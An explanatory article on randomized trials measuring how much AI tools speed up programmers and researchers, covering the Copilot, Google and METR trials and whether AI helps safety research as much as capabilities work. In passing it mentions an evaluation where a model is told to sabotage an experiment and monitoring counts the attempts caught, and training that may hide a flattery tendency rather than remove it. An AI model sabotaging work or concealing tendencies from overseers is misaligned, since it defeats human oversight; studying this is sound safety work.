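# Randomized trials of AI assistance for researchers: design, results, and comparing safety with capabilities work

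## What a trial of AI assistance measures

In a randomized trial of AI assistance, chance decides whether a person does a piece of work with or without AI tools. The experimenters then compare how long the work took, or how good it was, in the two conditions. The method comes from medicine, and economists and other social scientists adopted it long ago. In recent years researchers have used it to study large language models in fields from customer service and law to biology and software development. Policy writers often call these experiments "human uplift studies", where uplift is the change in human performance caused by access to AI. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies. They call the name a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants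 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

The pressing question for AI safety is whether AI speeds up the work of understanding and testing models as much as it speeds up the engineering that makes models more capable. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomized trial that answers it. The nearest evidence comes from trials with programmers and a few trials on research tasks, and how useful they are for the comparison depends on what they measured.

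### The time nobody can observe

Suppose a model's training run became unstable overnight, and a researcher working with an AI assistant finds the fault in three hours. Whether the assistant saved her time depends on how long the same search would have taken her without it, and nobody can find that out. She cannot repeat the search because she now knows where the fault is, and a colleague would bring different skills and a different knowledge of the code. Statisticians give every task two potential outcomes, in this case the time it would take with AI and the time it would take without. The effect of AI on her task is the difference between the two, which cannot be measured because only one of them can be observed.

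Averages are easier to estimate. Suppose she has four tasks. Two small ones would each take her 60 minutes without AI and 50 with it; two large ones would each take 240 minutes without AI and 250 with it. The average over all four is 150 minutes either way, so using AI on all of them wouldn't change her total time. But if she chooses to use AI only on the small tasks, where it helps, her records will show an average of 50 minutes with AI and 240 without. That looks like a nearly fivefold gain, but almost all of the difference comes from which tasks she chose to do with AI.

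Drawing the two AI tasks at random takes the choice away from her. Of the six possible pairs, four combine a small task with a large one and give the right answer, 150 minutes against 150. The other two produce large errors in opposite directions, so the average in each condition across all six draws is 150. Any single draw can still mislead, and with four tasks the risk is considerable. But the error now comes only from chance, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Statisticians can also quantify the remaining uncertainty, usually with a 95% confidence interval, which is a range computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial.

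### For whom, on what, against what

"AI saves researchers time" is too vague for any trial to estimate. A trial needs an estimand, the exact quantity it will estimate, which specifies the people, the tasks, the alternative being compared and the outcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking a claim by trying to state it in one sentence that names the people and tasks, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its interval, the comparison and the period.

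The best-known result in this area comes from a trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in code they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer on average when the developers were allowed to use AI than when generative AI was banned. The figure may differ for other developers, tasks or rules on AI use. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), which reports a trial with a different profession, notes that the setting, the tool and the design of the experiment account for substantial variation between trials' results.

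Readers most easily overlook the alternative that AI assistance is compared with. In their AI-disallowed condition, Becker and colleagues banned autocomplete tools built on language models but allowed search engines, some of which use AI internally. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had older kinds of autocomplete before Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, so any effect of Copilot is relative to those. Another complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they will do after some years of practice; a trial run today estimates the former.

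A trial needs an endpoint, an event or score chosen in advance to record how each task came out. If the task is to reproduce a paper's main result, the endpoint might be the time at which the researcher's script first prints a value within 2% of the published one. Or it might be the mark the work gets after eight hours from graders who don't know whether the researcher was allowed to use AI. These endpoints could easily give different results, since AI might help someone reach the right number quickly with code that no grader would trust. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that a sound causal estimate on a badly chosen measure is "a credible answer to the wrong question", and asks experimenters to commit to one primary outcome before they see data.

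People also do not always follow their random assignment. In METR's trial, developers in the AI-allowed condition could use AI but did not have to, and in about one in six of the AI-allowed screen recordings that the team labelled by hand, the developer prompted no AI model. In 3 of 54 labelled AI-disallowed recordings, the developer used AI anyway. Re-sorting such tasks by whether AI was actually used can bias the comparison. If researchers give up on AI whenever a task turns out to be hard, moving those tasks to the no-AI group would make AI look good for the same reason as in the four-task example, because the researchers' choices would again affect which tasks are in each group.

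An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing tasks according to the condition assigned, regardless of what people did afterwards. However, this dilutes the measured effect when people don't use AI on every task where it is allowed. If AI halves the time a task takes, but people use it on only half of their AI-allowed tasks, the average time for those tasks falls by a quarter, assuming all tasks are equally long. The effect on tasks where people used AI is a different estimand, and *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting it as a secondary check, after the intention-to-treat result.

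### Ratios, speeds and logarithms

When the outcome is time, the natural summary is the time ratio:

time ratio = average completion time with AI allowed ÷ average completion time with AI disallowed

A time ratio below 1 means AI saves time. The inverse of this ratio is the speedup factor, so a factor of 2 means the work takes half as long with AI. METR's 19% slowdown corresponds to a time ratio of 1.19 and a speedup factor of 0.84.

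Percentages invite a confusion here, because a change in time and a change in speed are different quantities. "19% longer" is a statement about time. "19% slower", read literally, says that speed fell by 19%, which is a somewhat worse result. On the side of savings the gap is much wider:

| Claim | Minutes for a task that takes 100 without AI | Time ratio | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 119 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
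| 19% slower | 123 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 50% faster | 67 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 50% less time | 50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use "speedup" and "slowdown" loosely, since they actually estimate the percentage change in time.

Most analysts do not work with minutes directly. They take logarithms first. One reason is that completion times are skewed: most tasks take an hour or two, a few drag on for days, and a single monster can swamp an average. Logarithms pull the monsters in. They also turn ratios into differences. Going from 120 minutes to 60 and going from 20 to 10 are the same step on a logarithmic scale, which suits an effect that one expects to be roughly proportional to the size of the task. The simplest version of the analysis is then a regression:

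log *T* = *α* + *β* · *AI* + *ε*

*T* is the time a task took, and *AI* is 1 if the task was randomized to allow AI and 0 if it was not. The constant *α* is the average log time without AI, and *ε* is everything else that affects task time. The coefficient *β* is the difference in average log time between the conditions, and raising *e* to the power *β* converts it to a time ratio. Becker and colleagues add a term for the developer's advance forecast of how long the task would take without AI, which removes much of the noise.

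The confidence interval is converted in the same way. METR (2026) gives the interval around its 19% estimate as +2% to +39%, or time ratios from 1.02 to 1.39. The estimated ratio of 1.19 is slightly below the midpoint of that range. In logarithms, the lower bound, estimate and upper bound are 0.02, 0.17 and 0.33, so the estimate is at the midpoint, up to rounding.

Converting *β* back to a ratio gives the ratio of average times only if the leftover scatter *ε* has the same distribution in both conditions, and AI might well change the scatter. Imagine two tasks that take 60 minutes each without AI. With AI, one takes 20 minutes because the assistant solves it at once, and the other takes 180 because the assistant misleads the researcher. The average log time is unchanged, so the regression gives a ratio of 1. But the total time has risen from 120 minutes to 200, a ratio of 1.67, and this is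 the figure that matters to someone paying for researchers' hours. Becker and colleagues also computed the plain ratio of average times and got a result similar to their regression's, so the distinction matters little in their case. It could matter more for research tasks, where AI may save a lot of time on one task and waste an afternoon on another.

### Benchmarks, surveys and usage data

Trials are slow and expensive, so most claims about AI's effect on research rest on other kinds of evidence. A benchmark measures how well an AI system does a fixed set of tasks alone under repeatable conditions, but not how much faster a person works with the system's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that benchmark scores leave out real bottlenecks, like ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

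Surveys can cover a whole company cheaply and show what researchers believe about their own speed, but they cannot show whether those beliefs are right. The developers METR studied thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had slowed them down. Observational data show how people use AI in their real work, but because the users chose the tasks, the data cannot show how long those tasks would have taken without AI. Amy Deng of METR used observational data of this kind, 5,305 transcripts from the coding agent Claude Code, to look for an upper limit on productivity gains.

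A trial does supply that missing time, as an average for the people, tasks and tools it included. The tools may have changed by the time anyone reads the result. In February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year before, but called its newer data "only very weak evidence" about how much.

### Three kinds of research work

Interpretability work is research into what happens inside a trained model and how that produces its behaviour. In a typical task, a company has trained a model to stop flattering its users, and a researcher has to find the internal signals that accompany flattery, switch them off, and see whether the behaviour goes away. The result helps show whether the training removed the tendency or only hid it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists checking whether training had its intended effect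 among the field's uses.

Evaluation work is designing, running and checking tests of what models can do or tend to do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which evaluators build a sealed-off copy of a company's research environment, instruct a model to sabotage an experiment in it, and count how many attempts the company's monitoring catches.

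Machine learning (ML) engineering is building and improving the code, data and training runs that make models more capable or efficient. One example is writing a faster version of a kernel, a small program that does one heavy computation on a graphics chip. This task has appeared in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. According to the paper's abstract, one AI agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the human experts did.

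These categories describe kinds of work, and they match the division between safety and capabilities only roughly. Safety teams do plenty of ML engineering, and interpretability can diagnose why a training method fails, which may help people build more capable models. A trial that found AI more helpful for kernels than for interpretability would therefore be evidence about those two kinds of work, and only indirectly about safety and capabilities teams.

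Still, the comparison matters because safety research can speed up and yet fall behind capabilities research. Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers need six years to develop the safeguards for some dangerous capability, and the capability itself is eight years away. The safeguards arrive two years early. If AI makes safety research 1.5 times as fast and capabilities research three times as fast, the safeguards take four years and the capability takes two years and eight months, so the safeguards arrive sixteen months late. This example assumes that faster tasks mean proportionally faster progress, which is a separate question. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a related problem: if development runs twice as fast, each generation of AI has half as long to help with safety research before its successor replaces it.

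Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI raises productivity more for safety teams or for others, though they suspect that safety may be harder to accelerate because progress in it is harder to measure. A forum essay, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, forecasts that most capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, and calls for repeated experiments like METR's in different research areas. One nonprofit researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought the most useful step would be measuring uplift directly at the frontier companies. Chan and colleagues also want companies to track how productivity gains differ between safety teams and others. They consider benchmarks and staff surveys the easiest places to start, and expect trials to take significantly more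 effort, partly because people with the relevant skills are expensive to recruit.

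## Setting the task or counting the output: the Copilot experiments

The best-known trials of AI in programming before METR's used one of two designs. In the first, experimenters gave every participant the same task and timed how long they took. In the second, a company gave an AI tool to a random share of its developers, and researchers counted what everyone produced in their normal jobs. The leading example of each design tested Copilot. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed, so the effects measured then are a poor guide to those of today's AI agents, which can edit files and run programs on their own. But both designs are still in use, and their weaknesses would also affect a trial with researchers.

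### The same task for everyone

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork in May and June 2022. They randomly assigned 45 to a group with Copilot and 50 to a group without it, who could still search the web. Everyone had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server normally receives requests for web pages and sends the pages back, but this one only had to turn the text of a request into the text of a reply. The fastest programmers earned $160 and the slowest $20.

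Measuring completion time required no human judgement. Timing began when a participant copied the starter code and ended with the first submission that passed all twelve automatic tests, which participants could read but not alter. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without. Peng and colleagues describe this 55.8% reduction in time as "55.8% faster", but it is a speedup factor of nearly 2.3 (a time ratio of 0.44). Their 95% interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, which corresponds to speedup factors from about 1.3 to 9. The trial is good evidence that Copilot saved time on this task, but the interval is too wide to establish how much.

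Those averages leave out everyone who did not finish. Thirty-five people in each group completed the task and the follow-up survey, so the comparison excludes 10 of the 45 people with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without it. Random assignment makes the original groups comparable, but the people who remain may not be. If Copilot helped a few struggling programmers finish who would otherwise have quit, their slow times would count in the Copilot group while similar people in the other group would be missing, and the trial would understate the time saved. The share of finishers was about 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, but the confidence interval runs from −11 to +25 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

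Two years later, Google ran the same kind of trial on its own staff with a harder task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) started from the web server task but wanted one closer to their engineers' daily work. Participants edited a set of ten files so that a made-up product would log its messages to Google's internal storage, and they worked until all tests passed. All 96 engineers first took training on three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code and wrote code from a description. Of these, 48 were then randomly assigned to turn the features on. All but three participants finished, taking an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without.

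The 21% reduction in time that people quote from this trial comes from a regression that adjusts for seniority, daily coding hours and habitual AI use. Its confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the result narrowly misses statistical significance, although a simple comparison of log times between the groups was significant. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they were evaluating their own team's tools.

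The newer tools produced a smaller time saving than the 2022 Copilot, though the two intervals overlap. Paradis and colleagues think the main reason is the participants, since Upwork freelancers probably vary much more in experience than Google engineers. Becker and colleagues instead point to the task, since a basic web server probably resembles a lot of the code in a model's training data, which would give AI an advantage it lacks in most real work. The two trials can't show which explanation is right, because the people, the tools and the task all differed.

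Giving everyone the same task removes a lot of noise, because nobody is slower just because they got a harder one. But the trial then tests only that task. Recruiting ten times as many programmers would narrow the confidence interval for the time saved on this web server, but it wouldn't show how much time is saved on other programs.

Small features of a task can greatly affect a trial's result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a trial they ran at the AI company Anthropic. Programmers used Trio, a Python library that was new to them, with or without a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, and 90% of the AI group finished within the 35-minute limit, compared with 60% of the control group. Screen recordings showed members of the control group getting stuck on Python details unrelated to Trio.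 Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone hints on those details. In the main trial, with 26 people in each group, the time difference was no longer significant. A difference at least that large would occur in about 39% of such trials even if AI had no effect.

With samples this small, chance could have affected the result. The time limit also hides part of any difference, since four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task and nobody in the AI group did. But the assistant could write complete solutions to both tasks on request, so one might still have expected it to save a lot of time. Shen and Tamkin attribute the lack of a large saving to how people used the assistant, with some spending up to 11 minutes composing questions. The AI group also scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz about the library. Recruiting online carries the risk that control participants will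 use AI anyway, as 35% did in the first pilot and about 25% in the second, against instructions. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings.

AI may also improve work without making it faster. In a pilot trial by the UK AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* team, 500 people did general office tasks with or without an early-2025 language model. Those with AI scored 25% higher overall but were not significantly faster. On two of the four tasks, AI raised quality by more than 20% and left the time about the same, so a trial that recorded only time would have missed the benefit. On a third, interpreting information for other people, it cut the time by 42% and left quality about the same. On the fourth, an open-ended planning task, it made no significant difference to either. The institute treats these results as preliminary because its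 sample was small.

Passing tests is a particularly narrow measure of quality, because code can pass and still be hard to work with. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) therefore added a second stage to a set-task experiment with 151 participants. In the first stage, people added a feature to a web application with or without AI. In the second, new participants each received one of those solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. They took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the original solution had been written with AI. This is mildly reassuring about the tools of late 2024. The same two-stage design would suit research code, which colleagues often have to reuse.

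### Counting what developers produce

A company deciding whether to buy Copilot cares more about its developers' output in their normal work than about how they do on a toy server. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials in which three companies randomized access to Copilot among developers doing their normal work. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it is added.

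The table gives each company's result for developers who took up Copilot. The intervals are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The last column shows Cui and colleagues' estimates from the same data using a method that does not rely on the randomization. This method compares the change in output when developers took up Copilot with the change among those who had not.

| Company | Developers | How chance decided access | Change in pull requests (95% interval) | Estimate without relying on randomization |
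|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Half got an email offer; the rest had to wait | +27% (+2% to +53%) | +8% |
| Accenture | 320 | 61% got an offer, training and encouragement from managers | +18% (−19% to +55%) | +53% |
| Anonymous manufacturer | 3,054 | Every team got an offer, on a random date within about six weeks | +54% (−30% to +138%) | +2% |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | | +26% (+6% to +46%) | +6% |

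At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails five months later raised the share to 42.5%, but developers in the control group soon began asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early. At Accenture, where managers encouraged people to use the tool, take-up levelled off at just over 60%.

The choice of estimand therefore matters. The intention-to-treat estimate for Microsoft and Accenture combined, before the control groups gained access, is 4.7% more pull requests among developers offered Copilot, with an interval from about −2% to +12%. The 26% figure instead estimates the effect on developers who took up Copilot because of the offer.

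Cui and colleagues use instrumental variables to estimate the effect of using Copilot from the effect of being offered it. At Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9% over the first 29 weeks. Their estimates imply that, averaged over those weeks, the share of developers who had taken up Copilot was about 18 percentage points higher in the group with the offer. If the offer changed output only by getting people to use Copilot, those additional users must account for the whole 3.9%, so the average effect on each of them is 3.9 ÷ 0.18, or about 22%. Cui and colleagues get the 27% in the table by giving more weight to the weeks when the gap in take-up was widest. The 3.9% figure is more relevant to a manager deciding whether to offer the tool without doing anything more to encourage its use, though take-up has grown since.

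The interval is wide, from 6% to 46%, despite the nearly 5,000 developers, partly because developers complete pull requests irregularly. At Microsoft, they completed at least one in only 37% of the weeks observed. The manufacturer had by far the most developers, but its result gets only about 6% of the weight in the combined estimate because the first teams had Copilot for at most six weeks before the last ones got it too. Comparing a few hundred people with and without Copilot for half a year could be more informative than comparing thousands for a month.

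The companies also did not register their analysis plans in advance, since they ran the trials for business reasons. Cui and colleagues do report a fourth trial, which Accenture abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimated effect on pull requests in that trial was −39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. They exclude it from the main result because it lacks data on who was using Copilot. Including it would lower the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

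### When the count rises but the work does not

Counting output in people's normal jobs avoids an artificial task, but AI can change what is being counted. Suppose 100 developers each complete one pull request a week. An AI assistant then makes it easy to write the description and tests that go with each request, so the developers do the same work but split one request in four into two smaller ones. The weekly count rises from 100 to 125, a 25% increase that is almost as large as the effect Cui and colleagues found.

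Randomization doesn't solve this problem, because the tool itself causes developers to split their work into more pull requests. The control group still submits 100 requests, so the trial correctly estimates that AI raises the number of pull requests by 25%, but it would be a mistake to read this as 25% more work. Becker and colleagues raise the same objection to counting lines of code, since AI can write longer code that does the same thing. Their own trial took a third approach, in which developers listed real tasks from their own projects and the researchers then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

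Cui and colleagues expect the scope of a pull request to stay fairly stable within a company, because it depends on local conventions. They also found that reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat higher share of requests after developers took up Copilot, which is evidence against a large increase in poor code. Among developers who took up Copilot at Accenture, however, the number of builds, or attempts to turn code into a working program, rose by 92%, while the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. The number of commits, the smaller changes that developers save along the way, hardly changed. One explanation is that developers were accepting Copilot's suggestions and compiling the program to see whether they worked. Counting builds as output would have made Accenture's developers seem almost twice as productive.

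Counting output can also miss a real gain, because developers who save an hour of coding may spend it in meetings or helping colleagues rather than producing more pull requests. This may partly explain why the company trials found a much smaller effect than Peng and colleagues did. The difference is larger than the headline figures of 56% and 26% suggest, because 55.8% less time per task means 126% more tasks per hour.

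Company studies from 2026 cover newer tools and do more to check whether developers are just splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the studies described here did not randomize. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, used 43 weeks of data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers to test whether heavier Copilot use was associated with more pull requests for the same amount of coding time. Smaller pull requests are one of the alternative explanations they test. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. Pull requests per developer nearly doubled after ten months, and the paper reports that neither splitting requests nor working longer explains the gain. But the developers' colleagues could not keep up with the reviewing, so a fair measure of the time saved would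 have to include the reviewers' time.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or the command-line version of Copilot in one week of January 2026 with engineers who had never used either. The comparison cancels out anything that affects both groups, such as a public holiday, but not something that affects only the first. For example, engineers might try an agent just as they start a busy new project. The last column of the table above suggests that such comparisons can be unreliable. At Microsoft, the non-randomized estimate was less than a third of the randomized one, and at Accenture it was nearly three times as large. The randomized estimates are also noisy, but because the error could go in either direction, there is no obvious way to correct for it.

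### Who gained most

In several of these trials, less experienced people seemed to benefit more. Peng and colleagues found this among their freelancers, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot raised pull requests by 39% among more recent hires versus 13% among longer-serving developers, and by 40% among junior staff versus 7% among senior staff. These differences could also be due to chance. The intention-to-treat results show a clearer gap, but recent hires were also more likely to take up Copilot and keep using it, so those results mix greater use with greater benefit. Borg and colleagues describe a trial with about 100 participants at ANZ Bank in which the people least proficient in Python gained the most from Copilot.

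Later trials haven't settled whether less experienced developers gain more from AI. At Google, senior engineers appeared to gain slightly more than junior ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to count much against the earlier pattern. Shen and Tamkin had only four participants with less than four years' experience. AI slowed METR's highly experienced developers, which fits the idea that experts gain least, but METR had no novices to compare them with. Peng and colleagues and Paradis and colleagues both found that people who spend more hours a day coding gained more from AI, although only Peng and colleagues' result was significant.

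A comparison of research fields has to account for experience, even if its effect is uncertain. If the interpretability researchers who volunteer are mostly students and the ML engineers mostly veterans, a difference between novices and experts could look like a difference between the fields.

### What each design would do to a comparison of fields

A set task has to be short and self-contained, with a clear way to tell when it is finished. Much of ML engineering already fits this description. For example, timing a kernel shows whether it runs faster. In interpretability, a task that fits is likely to be something like reproducing a published result, which is a small part of the job and may be in the model's training data.

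The choice of tasks could distort the comparison. Suppose that AI halves the time for tidy tasks and makes no difference to open-ended ones, and that without AI, tidy tasks take up 80% of an ML engineer's hours and 30% of an interpretability researcher's. The true time ratios are then 0.60 for ML engineering and 0.85 for interpretability. Dividing the second by the first gives about 1.4, where 1 would mean that AI helps both equally. A trial that sets only tidy tasks would find a time ratio of 0.50 in each field and so show no difference. A trial that sets open-ended tasks for interpretability and tidy ones for ML engineering would exaggerate the difference, giving a ratio of 2. The AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit on the open-ended task, which suggests that such distortion could occur in practice.

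Counting output avoids having to choose tasks, but the fields produce different things. An ML engineer may finish a week with several merged pull requests, while an interpretability researcher may finish with a graph and an argument about what it means, neither of which has to enter the shared code. Reporting percentage changes solves only part of this problem. Cui and colleagues used them because, before the trial, developers at Microsoft completed 0.86 pull requests a week and those at Accenture, who change clients' live systems and face more stages of review, completed 0.13. Percentages remove differences in how large a pull request is to begin with, but they don't help if AI leads ML engineers to split their work into smaller pieces and has no such effect on interpretability researchers. At Accenture, the results for the same people in the same jobs differed widely depending on whether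 pull requests, commits or builds were counted. A trial that counted pull requests in one field and completed experiments in the other could find a difference just as large even if AI helped both equally.

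## Randomizing participants' own tasks: METR's 2025 trial

Developers in METR's trial did their real work, but from a list of tasks fixed in advance, so splitting a task in two afterwards could not make anyone look more productive.

### From a list of issues to a merged change

Becker and colleagues recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects. Fifty-one people filled in a first survey, and 16 appear in the results. On average, these 16 had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects were on average about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. At least four of them are machine learning software, including the library scikit-learn, but these four account for only 40 of the 246 tasks, too few to say much about ML engineering.

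Each developer first listed issues, which are bug reports, feature requests and other items of work on a project. The experimenters asked them to break up any issue that would take more than about two hours. Around half of the issues existed only on the list made for the trial, but all of them were changes the developers wanted to make anyway. Developers forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and most also rated how familiar the work was. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that issue. Because randomization was by issue, every developer worked in both conditions, so a fast developer could not systematically favour either one.

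On AI-allowed issues, developers could choose their own tools. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run programs. They usually ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The experimenters gave everyone basic training in Cursor on a half-hour call. Developers could work on the issues in any order, and they typically recorded their screens as they worked.

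Work on an issue normally ended when its pull request was ready to merge into the project, usually after another developer had reviewed it. Participants reported how many minutes they actively worked before and after the review, and the trial's outcome is the sum. For someone who worked on an issue for two and a half hours, waited three days for a review and then spent 20 minutes on corrections, the outcome would be 2 hours and 50 minutes.

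This is a demanding endpoint. In preliminary tests, Becker and colleagues found that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own could often implement the core functionality for such an issue, but typically left out documentation, tests or formatting that the project required. AI would probably have looked better if the trial had measured only the time taken to get the core functionality working.

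Participants earned $150 an hour in both conditions, so they had no financial reason to hurry in either. Becker and colleagues decided against a bonus for each completed issue because it could have encouraged people to split issues into smaller ones or lower their standards.

### What the forecasts add

The trial's estimand is the percentage change in completion time, which is the time ratio minus 1. To estimate it, Becker and colleagues added the log of the developer's forecast to the regression of log time on condition:

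log *T* = *α* + *β* · *AI* + *δ* · log *F* + *ε*

*F* is the forecast of how long the issue would take without AI. The coefficient *δ* describes how actual times scale with the forecasts. If *δ* is 1, an issue with twice the forecast takes twice as long on average.

The forecast term corrects for chance differences in the size of the issues randomly assigned to each condition. Issues took 34% longer on average when AI was allowed, compared with the published estimate of 19%. But developers had forecast that, without AI, those issues would take an average of 116 minutes, against 106 for the others. Such a difference could easily arise by chance, and it makes AI look worse than it is. Dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts, 1.09, gives about 1.22, which removes most of the gap between the raw ratio and the regression's 1.19.

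Forecasts also reduce noise, and they take each participant only a few minutes. Among AI-disallowed issues, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59, so the forecasts account for about 35% of the variation in how long issues took. If the same holds for log times, adjusting for the forecasts narrows the confidence interval about as much as adding 50% more issues would.

Adjusting for the forecasts can work even if they are inaccurate. If every developer guessed half the true time, the error would only change the constant *α*. But developers must make their forecasts before the coin flip. A developer who already knew that an issue was AI-disallowed might forecast a longer time, and adjusting for that forecast would then remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

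By the end of the trial, 27 issues still had no review, so their correction times were unknown. Becker and colleagues assumed the average correction time in the same condition, which was 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 minutes without. They also tested two extremes, assuming an hour of corrections for every unreviewed issue in one condition and none in the other, then the reverse. The estimated slowdowns were 14% and 23%. The assumption therefore matters little, mainly because corrections are a small part of a two-hour task.

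### The gap between belief and measurement

The 19% increase in completion time has a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers and 88 outside experts had expected AI to save time. The experts had read a description of the trial and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI allowed | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 0.61 |
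| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% | 0.62 |
| Developers, forecast before each issue | −24% | 0.76 |
| Developers, looking back after the trial | −20% | 0.80 |
| Measured | +19% | 1.19 |

METR (2025) says, in explaining its choice of headline, that the evidence that developers overestimated AI's help is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The lower end of the interval for the slowdown is close to zero, so slightly different results might have left the slowdown in doubt. But even that lower end is 22 percentage points away from the time saving developers believed they had seen. METR still kept the slowdown in the headline because it was confident in the measurement and it seemed wrong to play down a result that clashed with its own earlier work on AI capabilities.

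The developers' forecasts for work without AI were nearly right on average, and almost all of the error was in their forecasts for work with AI, which suggests that they were not simply bad at estimating time. They forecast an average of 106 minutes per issue without AI and 87 minutes with it. Issues took 2.0 hours on average across both conditions, and the raw ratio between conditions was 1.34, which together imply actual averages of about 100 minutes without AI and 135 with it.

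The developers also had some sense of which issues AI would help with most, though they greatly overestimated how much time it would save overall. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving grew, and AI did not slow them down on issues where they expected it to save at least a third of their time.

After dozens of hours of work in the trial, the developers' estimate of how much time AI saved them had fallen only from 24% to 20%. One reason may be that nobody does the same issue twice, so a developer who spends three hours on an issue with AI never finds out that it would have taken two and a half without. Effort could also mislead them. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. Some reported that this felt easier, and 69% kept using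 Cursor after the trial. One participant later wrote that getting the agent to do repetitive work was more fun than doing it by hand, but he didn't think it was faster. If people judge speed partly by effort, easier work can feel faster even when it takes longer. This is only a conjecture, since other participants noticed no difference in effort.

The wording of the exit survey question can explain little of the gap. Developers gave one overall estimate and may have been thinking only of the issues on which they had used AI, but they used it in about five out of six of the AI-allowed recordings that the team labelled. If AI had cut the time by 20% on those and made no difference to the rest, the average saving would still have been about 17%.

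This is a serious problem for using staff surveys to compare how much AI speeds up safety and capabilities research. The developers' estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80). If ML engineers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by that much and interpretability researchers judged it correctly, a survey would show ML engineers getting 1.5 times as much speedup even if AI helped both groups equally. The comparison would be accurate only if both groups were off by the same factor, and there is no good reason to assume that. Progress is easier to see in some kinds of work than in others, which may well affect how accurately people judge their own speed.

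### Why AI might have slowed these developers

In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on nine. The current version adds another unclear explanation, that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to take part.

| Evidence | Possible explanations |
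|---|---|
| Supports it (5) | Too much optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacks |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the trial; unrepresentative issues; AI leading people to do more per issue; the order in which people did the issues; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; poor first drafts of pull requests; below-average skill with AI; waiting for output; not getting the best out of the models |
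| Contradicts it (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; breaking the rules or not using AI; unfinished issues; a fragile outcome measure; a fragile estimation method; outdated models |

Any explanation of the slowdown has to include the developers' optimism about AI. They were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who knew it was slowing them down could have stopped using it and worked at their normal speed. They kept using it, presumably because they believed it was saving them time.

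The best evidence about familiarity comes from ratings developers gave their issues before the coin flip. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of issues and on issues they could do without looking anything up. Their comments fit this pattern. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought an issue involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI. However, Becker and colleagues collected the ratings only for the second half of the issues.

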